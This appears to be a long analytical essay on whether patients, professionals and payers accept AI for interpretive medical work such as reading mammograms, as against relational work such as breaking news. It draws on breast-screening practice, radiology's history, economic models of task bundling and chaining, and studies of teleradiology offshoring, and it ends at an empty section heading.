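# Interpretive and Relational Work in Medicine: Does the Division Predict Where AI Is Accepted?

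## The two kinds of work and the prediction about AI

Medical work comes in two broad kinds. Interpretive work turns a signal, such as an image, a blood sample or a slide of tissue, into a finding or a diagnosis. In relational work, the value depends partly on the exchange between the professional and the person served, as when a doctor tells someone what a test found or a counsellor helps them decide what to do about it. Radiologists, who read medical images, are the usual example of interpretive work, and nurses and therapists are the usual examples of relational work.

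A common prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) is that people will accept machines for interpretive work and refuse them for relational work. Radiology attracted the boldest forecasts, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's remark in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas makes a more general prediction about relational work. He expects spending and jobs in rich countries to move towards a "relational sector", where the human provider is part of what the customer pays for, and he includes nurses and therapists in it. His experimental evidence, however, is about art. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, and an AI-generated print only 21% more. It is unclear how far this finding applies to patients.

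### One patient, from recall to counselling

A woman in England with no symptoms goes for a routine mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A mammographer takes the images and notes any lump or change in the skin. Image readers, including radiologists, then decide from the images whether to call her back. This is interpretive work, and they do it without meeting her.

If a woman's mammogram shows something that needs assessment, the screening service contacts her, and the work is no longer purely interpretive. *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment*, which the English programme updated in January 2026, says the service should write rather than phone, because a call may make her more anxious. The letter should not arrive on a Friday or at a weekend, and it should tell her that she can contact a specialist nurse.

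The assessment clinic mixes interpretive and relational work throughout. One person, the "responsible assessor", answers for the woman's case. This may be a breast radiologist, a consultant radiographer (a senior member of the profession that takes the images) or a breast clinician. The clinic team takes further images, usually adds an ultrasound scan, examines her, and takes a needle biopsy (a small sample of tissue) if the abnormality still looks suspicious. The staff do this with her in the room and may give her a provisional opinion at the time. A breast care nurse, whose work is highly relational, meets her at the start to gauge how anxious she is. Under the older *Clinical nurse specialists in breast screening* (2019), the nurse should also see her after a biopsy to check that she understood what the person who took it told her.

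The tissue goes to a laboratory, where the work is interpretive again. Laboratory scientists prepare the samples and often examine them first. O*NET's *Job Duties Custom List 29-1224.00*, an extract from the US government's database of occupational tasks, includes examining cell samples and passing abnormal slides to a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue and cells. In the English programme, a named consultant pathologist, or a trainee under that consultant's supervision, must report every specimen, according to *Breast screening quality assurance guidelines for screening pathology services*. The pathologist need not answer yes or no, since one of the standard categories, B3, means "of uncertain malignant potential".

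The whole team then meets, at least weekly, to compare the images, the physical examination and the pathology. If the pathology does not fit the images, the team may repeat the biopsy. Most of this work is interpretive, but the nurse attends as the woman's advocate and reports on how she is coping, so "mixed" is a fairer label.

If the diagnosis is cancer, the English programme requires a clinician and a specialist nurse to tell her. Before the programme's 2026 revision, the nurse only had to be present. Telling her is the central relational step. The treatment discussion that follows is mixed, because a surgeon, or an oncologist if drugs are being considered, has to work out what the pathology means for her and find out what she wants. In Public Health Wales' *Your breast screening assessment appointment*, the breast surgeon has this discussion with her, supported by a breast care nurse.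 Finally, if her relatives have had the disease, she may see a genetic counsellor. This role is also mixed, because a genetic counsellor may interpret genetic tests and also provides psychological counselling, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute's *Genetic Counseling*.

Other countries and clinics divide this work differently. In the United States, the person who reads the images is often the person who breaks the news. When the Society of Breast Imaging surveyed its members for *Radiologist-Patient Communication* (2019), 93% of the radiologists said they directly tell patients about abnormal mammograms that need a biopsy and about biopsy results that need surgery. These are specialists reporting on themselves, and 71% of them rated their own communication skills as excellent, so the figure for all radiologists who read mammograms is probably lower. In England, a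 nurse with advanced training may also do both, reading images and giving patients malignant results.

### How radiologists came to work out of sight

Most patients never meet the doctor who reads their scan, though breast imaging is an exception. In a survey publicised by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), only 53.5% of patients who had had a CT scan knew that radiologists were physicians. The lack of contact is partly due to the nature of the work and partly historical.

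Otoni, Cohen and Bitencourt (2018) write in *Physician-patient communication in diagnostic examinations* that radiologists in the early years of the specialty carried out the examination, interpreted it and told the patient the result. But practice probably varied. Mody (2008), in *Editorial, The Practice of Radiology, Ethical Considerations*, a reprint of a 1954 text from Bombay's Tata Memorial Hospital, recalls a long period in which most radiologists only took the pictures and sent them to physicians and surgeons, who interpreted them.

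Two changes then pulled radiologists away from patients. First, technicians took over the examination. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Radiology History* (2020) recounts that the head of the X-ray division at Johns Hopkins hired a former photographer, W. Ross Mitchell, as its first technical staff member. Otoni and colleagues date formal qualification requirements for technicians to 1922 in the United States and 1957 in Brazil. Second, radiologists began addressing their reports to the referring doctor instead of the patient. Gary Glazer and Julie Ruiz-Wibbelsmann of Stanford, whose account appears in Health Imaging's *Radiology*, trace this to the 1920s, when the American Roentgen Ray Society urged the change because radiologists wanted other physicians to regard them as fellow medical professionals.

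Payment reinforced the pattern. In the 1930s the insurer Blue Cross classed radiology as a hospital service, so hospitals did the billing. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, let radiologists bill for themselves from 1965, but Glazer and Ruiz-Wibbelsmann argue that fee-for-service payment still discourages them from spending time with patients. CT scanning distanced radiologists further from patients from the 1970s.

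Patients do not seem to have asked for radiologists to stay out of view. Otoni and colleagues cite a University of Texas study in which 92% of patients wanted the radiologist to tell them a normal result and 87% wanted the same for an abnormal one. In an American survey, 89% of radiologists thought they should tell patients normal results, but 33% thought so when the abnormality was severe. The radiologist's customary absence complicates any test of the prediction. If patients accept a machine as the reader of their scans, it may be because reading is interpretive, or because after a century of this custom they were already used to not seeing the reader.

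### Tasks, roles and the senses of acceptance

A task is one piece of work, such as reading a mammogram. A role is the bundle of tasks that a profession holds, and a machine may take over a task without taking over the role. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) draws much the same distinction for jobs in general. How much the distinction matters for radiology depends on how much of the role is reading, and estimates differ widely. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, cites a study that followed staff radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 and found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. Watts, in a trade report, gives about 67%. Radiologists who work remotely may well read for nearly the whole day. By Mousa's and Watts's figures, a machine that took over all the reading would leave a radiologist with roughly a third to two-thirds of the present working day.

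Substitution means that AI does a task alone. Assistance means that a human still does the task or signs for it. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) builds a small economic model on this difference. A job in the model consists of two tasks, and AI can either help with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other. The outcome depends on the cost of separating the tasks. If the cost is low (a weak bundle), AI takes over the task and the job shrinks. If it is high (a strong bundle), AI improves the work but the human stays. The recalled woman's case seems to contain both kinds of bundle. Reading her first mammogram is easy to separate from the rest of her care, since the reader never meets her. Scanning her breast with ultrasound, deciding where the needle should go and telling her what is happening would be much harder to separate.

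"Acceptance" also covers several things that can vary independently. Patients' stated views are the easiest to collect. In a 2026 survey, *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetes Self-Management*, 50% of participants preferred AI for collecting and tracking their data and 48% preferred a clinician for personal reflection. These results roughly fit the prediction, but only 33% preferred AI for interpreting the data.

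What patients do may differ from what they say in surveys. In a reply to Ben West's post *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs* on the online forum LessWrong, a reader described turning to the chatbot Claude during a frightening eye problem, for calm as much as for information, and then going over the scan results with it because they suspected the doctor had missed something. This is only one enthusiast's story, but it is an example of a patient choosing a machine for both interpretive and relational work.

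Professionals count as accepting AI when they act on its output. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced a tool that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the tool's positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Because they still read every scan themselves, the drop shows growing acceptance of AI as an assistant but is weak evidence about acceptance of AI as a substitute.

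Finally, laws can forbid AI that everyone else would accept, and payers can decline to fund it. West (2025) checked ten randomly chosen AI radiology products and found that patients could legally use none of them. Only one had a billing code, and providers could bill for it only in combination with human work. The sample is small, but it shows that a patient's willingness to let a machine read a scan often has no practical effect.

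### The prediction and its rivals

One testable version of the prediction is that, when AI is as accurate as the professional it would replace, people accept the substitution in interpretive tasks and refuse it in relational ones.

For a mammogram, accuracy means finding the cancers without too many false alarms, as checked by biopsy. For the conversation about the result, it can only mean that the information is correct and complete. If accuracy also included warmth or comfort, nobody could refute the prediction, because any refusal of a machine counsellor would count as proof that it counselled worse.

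The prediction fails if patients, professionals or payers refuse an equally accurate machine reader, or if they accept a machine that delivers diagnoses or counsels patients. A weaker version, that AI is more accepted for interpretive tasks than for relational ones, fails if the gap disappears after controlling for other differences between the tasks. AuntMinnie's *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader* reports a survey in which 67.2% of patients said they would prefer a radiologist to read their images even if AI were more accurate. Reading images is a standard example of an interpretive task, so this preference would seriously weaken the prediction if patients also acted on it.

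Several factors other than the division between interpretive and relational work could explain where AI is accepted. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarises a talk in which Garicano treats regulation and a "humanness premium" as separate protections for a job. He also gives accountability as a reason AI cannot hold authority. Of these, only the humanness premium resembles the relational half of the prediction.

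One rival predictor is the stakes of an error. Telling the recalled woman that her biopsy was benign and telling her that she has cancer are the same relational task, yet by 2019 nurses in most English services were giving benign results in a phone call of five to ten minutes. If stakes determine acceptance, people could accept AI for that call and for passing an obviously normal mammogram, but refuse it for the cancer conversation and for reading the tissue slide. The interpretive/relational division instead groups the mammogram and the slide together as interpretive work.

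Another possible explanation is who answers for the result. In English screening, a named assessor signs off each case, and a second assessor reviews it if no biopsy was taken. *Patient Views on AI in Radiology* reports a 2026 survey by Maclean and colleagues in which support for AI dropped when it seemed to reduce personal contact, but also when it competed with specialists or acted without a responsible doctor. If accountability determines acceptance, people should accept AI in either kind of work if and only if a clinician signs off.

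The simplest rival explanation is that acceptance depends on performance. The 2025 review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* found that some cancer patients would trust AI alone, particularly when its diagnoses are more accurate. If so, acceptance should rise as the systems improve, for conversation as well as for images.

If law and payment rules determine where AI is accepted, acceptance should change at a border, or on the day a rule changes, while the task stays the same. Of the rival explanations, this is the hardest to separate from performance. A commenter on West's post objected that AI reading may be illegal partly because it does not yet work well enough to be made legal. West agreed that regulators had probably not found these products more clearly safe and effective than eyeglasses, but replied that this is a high bar, because customers in the United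 States need an examination by a licensed optometrist before a shop may sell them a pair.

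## Theories of why some professional tasks can be handed to machines

Predictions about which machines people will accept usually rely on a theory of what machines can do. Economists and sociologists have developed separate theories, and neither group divides tasks quite as the common prediction does, into interpretive and relational work.

### Rules and tacit skill

The best-known economic theory sorts tasks by whether anyone can write down how to do them. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, called a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, as in monitoring the temperature of a steel finishing line. A task is non-routine if nobody understands the procedure well enough to turn it into code. Their examples included driving through city traffic and reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque. Most adults find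 both easy, but both tasks rely on tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know how to do but cannot fully explain.

In the formal model, output is $Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} L_N^{\beta}$, where $L_R$ is routine labour, $C$ is computer capital, $L_N$ is non-routine labour, and $\beta$ (between 0 and 1) is the weight of the non-routine work. The equation adds $L_R$ and $C$, so a computer can replace a routine worker, whose wage falls along with the price of computing. Non-routine labour multiplies that sum, so each hour of it produces more as computers get cheaper. American data from 1960 to 1998 fitted the model well. The shift away from routine tasks was small in the 1960s, sped up in every later decade and was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest.

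Autor and colleagues counted medical diagnosis as non-routine, along with persuading and managing people. Their theory therefore treats interpretive and relational work alike, as protected from automation, and implies that computers will make the people who do either more productive.

Two of the three economists later restated the theory in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (Levy and Murnane, 2005), arguing that a computer can replace a person only if someone can put the information into a form the computer can use and express the processing as rules. A doctor's first diagnosis meets neither condition, since the doctor listens to the patient while recalling the patient's history and noticing avoided eye contact or a broken-off sentence. Their closest example to image reading was an operation in which two radiologists, guided by live scans, placed a stent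 in an artery near a young man's brain. Software could turn X-ray absorption into a picture, but nobody could write rules for turning the picture into hand movements. This example mixes reading with manual skill, so it is weaker evidence about diagnosis than the 2003 classification.

Levy and Murnane themselves described another gap in the theory. Their "rules" included statistical rules estimated from past cases. Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, had used a large sample of old mortgages to estimate how well fourteen items on the application predicted default. This did not require anyone to explain how an experienced lender judges a borrower. Image reading was therefore safe from automation only as long as nobody could estimate a similar rule for images. In a footnote, Autor and colleagues had described neural networks, which learn in this way, as having had little effect so far.

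Early mammography software generally followed fixed rules and could not learn from the X-rays it processed, according to *AI Systems Augment Human Diagnosticians*, a summary of a New Yorker article by the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, works more like the mortgage equation but with millions of weights instead of fourteen. Given enough scans with known diagnoses, it can find the pattern without anyone describing what a radiologist sees, so the tacit knowledge involved no longer prevents the task from being automated.

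Conversation later lost the same protection. In 2013, Levy and Murnane's *Dancing with Robots* could still illustrate the limits of computers with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which gave a list of kennels when asked whether a dog can jump over a house. Language models trained on examples of text now easily handle such questions and long unscripted conversations. The processing condition therefore gives little protection to either reading or talking. The information condition still matters because a computer may lack information that the doctor has.

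Levy and Murnane also expected rule-based work to move abroad, because it is easier to explain to a stranger and to monitor. Levy and Kyoung-Hee Yu later examined this for radiology in a field study of India.

### Radiologists as information specialists

By 2016 some doctors were predicting the opposite of what the 2003 theory implied for diagnosis. In *Adapting to Artificial Intelligence*, the radiologist Saurabh Jha and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that software would take over much of the work of extracting information from scans and tissue slides. Radiologists and pathologists would become "information specialists" who manage that information and relate it to the patient's clinical situation. Jha and Topol also speculated that the two specialties would merge, as Drogt (2024) notes in *The Promise of AI for Image-Driven Medicine*.

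Jha and Topol predict that machines will get from the image to a finding, while doctors will decide what the finding means for a particular patient. Both tasks are interpretive, and neither requires the doctor to talk to the patient. If their forecast is right, the important boundary falls within interpretive work, and the usual contrast between radiologists and nurses does not capture it.

### Emotional and connective labour

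Sociologists began instead with work done on people's feelings. Arlie Hochschild introduced the idea of emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983), a study mainly of flight attendants at Delta Air Lines. Emotional labour means managing one's own feelings, for a wage, to create a display that puts someone else in the right state of mind. Delta's trainers, for example, encouraged attendants to imagine that a rude passenger had suffered some trauma. Hochschild distinguished "surface acting", in which workers change only their expression, from "deep acting", in which they produce the feeling itself.

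Hochschild was mostly worried that emotional labour may make workers lose touch with their own feelings. Her book does not discuss automation as an argument of its own, and it gives only limited support to the idea that machines cannot do the job. A machine without feelings cannot do emotional labour in her sense. But a passenger who gets a surface-acted smile is already getting a display with no matching feeling behind it, and a machine may well be able to supply a display. The machine would lack the inner effort, but it is not obvious that the customer needs that.

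In *The Last Human Job* (2024), Allison Pugh draws on years of interviewing and observing people such as therapists, doctors, teachers and chaplains to describe what she calls connective labour. The worker understands another person and shows it, and that person feels seen. Unlike emotional labour, this takes two people, because it fails if the patient does not recognise the understanding as accurate. Pugh argues that connective labour produces trust and a sense of dignity, and that scripts, checklists and overloaded schedules were degrading it before AI arrived.

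Her argument could rest on any of three different claims about machines, and they have very different consequences.

One theory is that machines lack the skill to work out what a frightened person feels and respond to it well. A commentary in Education Week (2004) made this claim about "complex communication", such as teaching and negotiating, on the grounds that much of the information is non-verbal or comes up unexpectedly. Language models have weakened the claim a lot for text. It is stronger where the important signal is in the patient's face or posture, though cameras and microphones may weaken it there too.

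Another theory is that feeling seen improves outcomes by leading patients to reveal more, follow advice more closely or cope better. Trials can test this, and the results could go either way. Some people may reveal more to a machine because it cannot think less of them.

The last theory is that patients value attention because it comes from another person, who has limited time and could have judged them harshly, and that no improvement in software would supply this. It is close to Imas's idea that human origin is part of what the customer buys. One way to test it is to give patients identical words and vary only whether the words are labeled as coming from a person or from AI.

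Only the claim about being human implies that people will refuse an equally good machine in relational work. If the problem is skill or outcomes, patients should become more accepting as the machines improve, which the performance explanation already predicts. Pugh's account seems to combine all three claims, so evidence that a chatbot comforts people would undermine only part of it.

The human claim also applies to interpretive work, although there it concerns the professional. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration* describes a study of Danish hospitals in which clinicians drew part of their identity from interpreting images themselves. Some made their own assessment before looking at the AI's, to keep a sense of being in charge. The article gives no figures for how common this was, but if it is common, doctors may resist AI in reading scans for much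 the same reason that patients are thought to resist it in counselling.

### Bundles and chains

None of these theories directly explains what happens to a job when a machine can do part of it. In the model of weak and strong bundles, that depends on the cost of separating the part from the rest. Garicano gives the example of travel agents in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of their work, and employment of travel agents in the United States is now more than 60% below its dot-com-era peak. The agents who remain plan complicated trips and charge for it. Travel agents' average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

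Markus' Academy reports that Garicano puts radiology among the strong bundles because radiologists also talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. Their pay is consistent with this. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, gives an average of $571,000 for 2025, and Mousa gives $520,000. But growing demand for scans, or laws that require a human reader, could produce high pay without any bundling. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, quoted by Willison (2025), says that he knows of no identified task at which human radiologists beat AI, yet their numbers are growing, so the view of a job as a bundle of tasks may be incomplete. He suspects that people find this view plausible mainly for jobs they do not know well. The same problem may affect surveys that ask the public whether AI could replace a whole occupation.

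Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model the links between tasks directly. They assume that the qualities of a job's tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole job. In their model, if a machine takes over reading scans, the radiologist has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better, which can raise the radiologist's income.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, show that links between tasks can also work against the human. They treat a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the result, repeating until it is right. AI can also do several steps in a row, in which case the person checks only the last one. Their numerical example has three unnamed steps, which could plausibly be the parts of reading a follow-up scan, with times in minutes:

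| Step | By hand | Checking one AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the scan with earlier ones | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Weighing the finding against the referral letter | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Writing the report | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

The expected time with AI is the checking time divided by the chance of success. If each step is assigned separately, the fastest plan is for the radiologist to do the first two steps and AI to write the report, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three steps and the radiologist checks only the report, the chance that all three succeed is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90, or about 26%, so AI needs about 3.9 attempts on average. Each attempt takes four minutes to check, for a total of only 15.6 minutes. It is therefore faster to give AI even the step it does worst, because if the radiologist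 did that step, AI could no longer do all three in a row with a single check at the end.

The order of the steps matters too. In another of their examples, AI does two steps fairly well (8 minutes by hand, 6 to check, 70% success) and two badly (the same figures as the referral letter above). If the two kinds of step alternate, the fastest plan uses no AI and takes 28 minutes. If the two steps AI does well are adjacent, it does both with a single check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. The recalled woman's assessment clinic looks more like the alternating case, since the staff switch between talking, scanning and needle work.

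The three-step chain would still take less time than the 35.4-minute plan if checking the report took nine minutes instead of four. But the model assumes that the check catches every failure, and this is its weak point in medicine. A radiologist who sees only a fluent report may not be able to tell that the AI ignored the referral letter. A hospital that cannot detect such errors would have good reason to keep a person in the middle of the chain.

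Bundling can also protect a role while making it worse for many of the people in it. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans finds that automation splits a job when the machine has standardised interfaces, but can widen it when running the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context. He also finds that the top job may survive while the less expert role beneath it disappears. In Agten's pessimistic scenario in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026), the profession splits into a few highly paid specialists who handle complex cases and govern the AI, others who do hands-on work such as ultrasound and biopsies, and a large remote workforce that checks AI output for little more than a trainee's pay.

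### Do reading and telling come apart?

The common prediction assumes that reading a scan and telling the patient about it are separable. There are objections from both directions.

One objection to handing image reading to machines is that an image alone often does not settle the diagnosis. Drogt's study draws on interviews with ten radiologists, seven pathologists and four computer scientists at one Dutch university hospital. One pathologist said that a single tissue image could fit 20 clinical diagnoses, especially in inflammatory disease, and that choosing between them depends on the patient's situation. A radiologist described searching old reports for whatever was relevant to the new scan and expected AI to be useless at this. Another called the work AI could not do "real interpretation". Most of the doctors were happy for AI to do some preliminary work, provided a specialist made the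 final judgment and took responsibility for it.

CheXpert, a tool for reading chest X-rays, had similar problems. According to The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026), it could not take over a radiologist's whole diagnostic job because it could not process the histories and conversations that radiologists rely on.

These are good reasons to doubt a machine that sees only the image, but they do not show that reading scans is relational work. Much of the context is in old reports and referral letters, which language models can now search. Drogt published in 2024 but did the interviews in 2020 and 2021, before such models were widely used, so the radiologist's doubt on this point is probably out of date. The rest of the context comes from talking to the patient, which most radiologists do not do either. Garicano says that radiologists read a scan better after speaking with the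 patient, which is plausible, but he cites no study. If he is right, separating the two tasks already makes readings somewhat less accurate.

Some readings also need less context than others. The Dutch hospital was already using software to determine a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand, and the radiologist checked only that the software had marked the joints correctly. The doctors in the study said more generally that AI's usefulness depends on the task.

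The objection from the telling side is that whoever delivers a result must be able to answer the questions that follow. Suppose the recalled woman hears that her biopsy fell into the uncertain category, B3. She may ask whether she has cancer, whether she needs an operation, and whether her sister should have a test. Someone who can only read out the result could not answer even the first question, however kind they are. Levy and Murnane similarly argued, about communication in general, that handing a calculus book to an eight-year-old transfers the information but not the understanding, and that the person explaining has to notice what went wrong.

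Garicano argues that unpredictable demand keeps a job's tasks together. If a hospital knew in advance which conversations would stay simple, it could give those to a machine or a less specialised worker. Often it does not know, and switching halfway is expensive. A customer service company in Hangzhou that had used AI for two years kept its human agents partly for this reason. Hospitals can sometimes predict which conversations will be simple, however. A benign biopsy result probably means that few difficult questions will follow, which may be why nurses in England can give it by phone.

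This objection shows that telling the patient requires interpretive knowledge, but not that the teller must be human. A system that can read the scan and hold a conversation might answer the patient's next question better than a nurse who has never read one. AI could also interpret the scan while the nurse does the talking. Garicano himself suggests that a nurse practitioner with AI support may handle cases that used to require a doctor. If so, AI would make it easier to separate the conversation from the doctor's role.

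If both objections are right, AI should replace people earliest in interpretive tasks where the image alone answers the question, such as assessing bone age, and in relational tasks where the answer raises few further questions, such as telling a patient that a result is benign.

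## Teleradiology: image reading moved away from the patient

Teleradiology is the reading of medical images at a distance from the patient and the hospital. Well before deep learning reached radiology, it tested whether interpretation could be done away from the bedside. Hospitals adopted it widely, but the readers nearly always held the same qualifications as the hospitals' own radiologists. If reading depended on being near the patient, distant readers should have done it badly, or hospitals should have refused to use them. If it was as separable as the common prediction assumes, cheaper readers abroad should have taken over much of the work.

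### How distant reading works

A hospital stores its digital scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which a radiologist elsewhere can open over a network. The European Society of Radiology (ESR) distinguishes two arrangements in its *ESR teleradiology survey* (2016). Under insourcing, radiologists work off site but keep the same employer. Under outsourcing, the hospital sends its scans to a teleradiology company with its own radiologists.

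In the United States, much of the outsourcing began with night work. A small hospital's emergency department may produce only half a dozen scans a night, too few to pay for a radiologist on a full night shift. Waking a daytime radiologist at 3 a.m. risks errors and takes time from better-paid day shifts. "Nighthawk" companies pool scans from many hospitals to keep their radiologists busy, and some station them in places such as Sydney, where it is daytime. *Offshoring Radiology Services to India* (Levy and Yu, 2006) attributes these companies' advantage to scale rather than low wages. By 2005, at least 1,000 American hospitals, about one in five, were buying such a service.

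The hospital usually bought a preliminary read, a provisional report to guide care that night. The next morning a radiologist at the hospital's own practice read the scan again and signed the final read, the report that counts legally and that insurers pay for. Levy and Yu explain this expensive double reading partly as a quality check and partly by Medicare's refusal to pay for work done abroad. It also reassured practices that feared losing control over their patients.

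Some evidence suggests that distance did little harm to accuracy. Arjun Kalyanpur, a radiologist who trained at Yale, spent a month in Bangalore reading the same emergency scans as his colleagues at Yale. He recalls in Carey's *Teleradiology leader discusses Indian radiology hub, AI initiatives* that the readings from Bangalore were slightly faster and slightly more accurate, and that two independent reviewers validated the data. He thinks distant readers benefit from fewer interruptions. Kalyanpur later founded a teleradiology company, so he has an interest in the result, and one month of emergency scans is weak evidence about harder cases.

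Off-site radiologists often work with less information. In the ESR's survey of its members, 49% said the off-site radiologist could see earlier scans and results, but only 18% said they could see everything relevant about the patient. About 16% said nobody could discuss the results with the off-site radiologist. The Dutch radiologists raised the same problem of missing context when discussing AI, but here it affected fully trained doctors.

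### Levy and Yu's fieldwork

By 2006 journalists were citing teleradiology as evidence that globalisation threatened highly educated workers as much as call-centre staff. Levy and Yu set out to check this. Yu visited India briefly in 2004 and returned for three weeks of fieldwork in the summer of 2005, when two teleradiology companies agreed to be studied. Levy interviewed radiologists in the United States and watched them work. Levy and Yu both interviewed radiologists and researchers in Britain and Singapore by telephone.

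Only about fifteen Indian radiologists were reading American scans, and Levy and Yu did not expect the number to grow much, even though the wage gap was as large as the journalists had assumed. A radiologist in Mumbai or Bangalore probably earned less than $35,000 a year, about one-eighth of an American radiologist's income. When American scans did go abroad, an American radiologist living there usually read them. Levy and Yu found no sign that radiologists in any client country had lost their jobs.

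One reason was that India had few radiologists to spare. Its professional association counted 5,500 for a population of 1.08 billion, while the United States had about 27,000 for 298 million. At least a third of the Indian radiologists held a lower diploma that did not include a residency, the years of supervised hospital work required in the United States. Scanners were also scarce, so many trainees learned to use only one kind. India was adding 256 radiologists a year whose qualifications other countries would recognise, and its own hospitals were already short of them.

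The other reason was that foreign clients could not easily judge the work. In Levy and Murnane's theory, rule-based work is easy to monitor from a distance. Reading scans is not, because every case is somewhat different and a few good readings are little evidence of a radiologist's skill. Clients and governments therefore rely on credentials, and most Indian radiologists lacked the ones they required.

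Two companies that Levy and Yu call Firm A and Firm B show how much American board certification mattered. Two radiologists who had this certification, which requires passing the specialty's national examination, ran Firm A, so it could sell ordinary night reads. Radiologists with only Indian certification helped them, much as trainees help senior doctors in an American hospital. Firm B could not recruit anyone with American certification, so it proposed that fully trained Indian radiologists work as "virtual residents" and send preliminary reports straight to American emergency rooms. It argued that trainees without certification already read scans at night in American teaching hospitals, and that an American radiologist would read every scan again in the morning. Firm B piloted the service for several months, but it could not get malpractice insurance because no certified radiologist checked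 the reports before they went out. Without insurance it could not attract customers, and it gave up.

Firm B had more success with the less regulated job of assembling the cross-sections from a scanner into three-dimensional models. An American teaching hospital sent it duplicates of night and weekend cases and criticised the results for seven months, until the hospital's staff could not tell the Indian work from their own. This was possible because the hospital had written protocols for the task. The hospital still did its weekday work in-house, because it thought conversations between the technicians, researchers and doctors led to new ideas.

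Other countries were more open to having scans read abroad. In 2004 Britain's National Health Service gave the company Alliance Medical a five-year contract, worth £95 million, to take and read MRI scans. Alliance first used radiologists elsewhere in the European Union, many of them in Belgium, but their reports came late and used terms that British doctors misunderstood. The health department appointed a professor of radiology to oversee an audit, and Alliance moved much of the reading back to English-speaking radiologists. Singapore's government sent X-rays from public clinics to India, and results came back the same day instead of after two weeks. After local radiologists complained, the government tightened the rules and promised regular random audits.

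Levy and Yu concluded that computers threatened the profession more than offshoring did. This was a bold judgment in 2006, when American regulators had approved only two programs for reading images, both as second opinions. It is also somewhat at odds with their own theory, in which tacit knowledge protects a job from both computers and foreign workers. They argued by analogy with speech recognition. Twenty years earlier, software could not handle most human speech, but by 2006 it was taking over the transcription of doctors' notes, work that had only recently moved to India and the Philippines. They expected software to take over the reading of simpler images too.

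### Four barriers to a reader abroad

The American College of Radiology (ACR), the main professional body for US radiologists, set up a task force in 2003 to study image reading done abroad. In *Report of the ACR Task Force on International Teleradiology*, Van Moore, Allen and colleagues saw no inherent technological difference between readings done in the United States and elsewhere. The obstacles they describe are legal and financial.

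A state licence is the most basic requirement. Each American state licenses its own doctors, and the task force wanted the reader to hold a licence in the state where the patient had the scan. A reader who covers hospitals in many states needs many licences. Foreign graduates also have to complete an American residency and pass American board examinations, and American and foreign applicants competed for about 500 radiology residencies a year. Levy and Yu accept that such rules protect patients, who cannot judge a radiologist's competence, but add that the rules also restrict competition.

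Hospital privileges are a separate permission that each hospital grants to individual doctors after checking their credentials. The task force considered it unacceptable for a radiologist to read a hospital's scans without privileges there, even with the right state licence.

Malpractice cover was harder to arrange from abroad because an American court cannot easily make a doctor in another country appear or pay. Some insurers, including Lloyd's of London, sold it, while others refused or limited it. An insurer in Washington State had never received a claim about a foreign reading and did not want one, because it was unsure about liability and quality. The task force thought that the threat of losing a licence was the strongest way to hold such a doctor to account, but it does not compensate an injured patient.

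Medicare's payment rule was the most direct barrier. American law bars the programme from paying for nearly all services provided outside the country. *Services Not Provided Within United States* (2007), from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, applies the ban to subcontracted work. If a radiologist in India analyses a Medicare patient's scan, Medicare will pay neither the radiologist nor the American facility for that analysis. According to Levy and Yu, the restriction dates from years earlier and was meant for cases such as patients who went to Mexico or Canada for treatment.

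Medicare's rule against paying for services performed abroad takes no account of who reads the scan. In AAPC's *Medicare Won't Reimburse International Services*, a question-and-answer column for medical billing staff, a New York practice described a patient who complained that its doctors were not "old enough" and insisted that the most senior radiologist read her scan. He was in Europe and reported on the scan from there, so the practice could not bill Medicare for his work. State licences, hospital privileges and insurance all relate to the reader's competence or to who answers for a mistake. Medicare would have paid if the same doctor had read the same scan in New York, which makes the rule a clear example of acceptance changing at a border while the task stays the same.

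Medicare's restriction on overseas reads also shaped the industry. Nighthawk Radiology Services, then the largest American teleradiology company, had offices in Sydney and Zurich that could not produce final reads for Medicare patients. In 2007 it paid $53 million for a competitor whose doctors all worked in the United States, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *CMS makes it specific*.

Even without these barriers, the savings might have been modest. For a CT or MRI scan, 80 to 85% of Medicare's payment went to the scanner's owner and the rest to the radiologist. The Yale radiologist Howard Forman also pointed out in 2006 that radiology practices, not insurers, usually decided whether to send work away. In *Offshoring, teleradiology, and the future of our specialty*, he expected practices to do this only when covering the night themselves would cost more than it earned. He also thought much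 of a radiologist's value lay in direct contact with other doctors and patients, which distance reduces.

### The Massachusetts General Hospital plan

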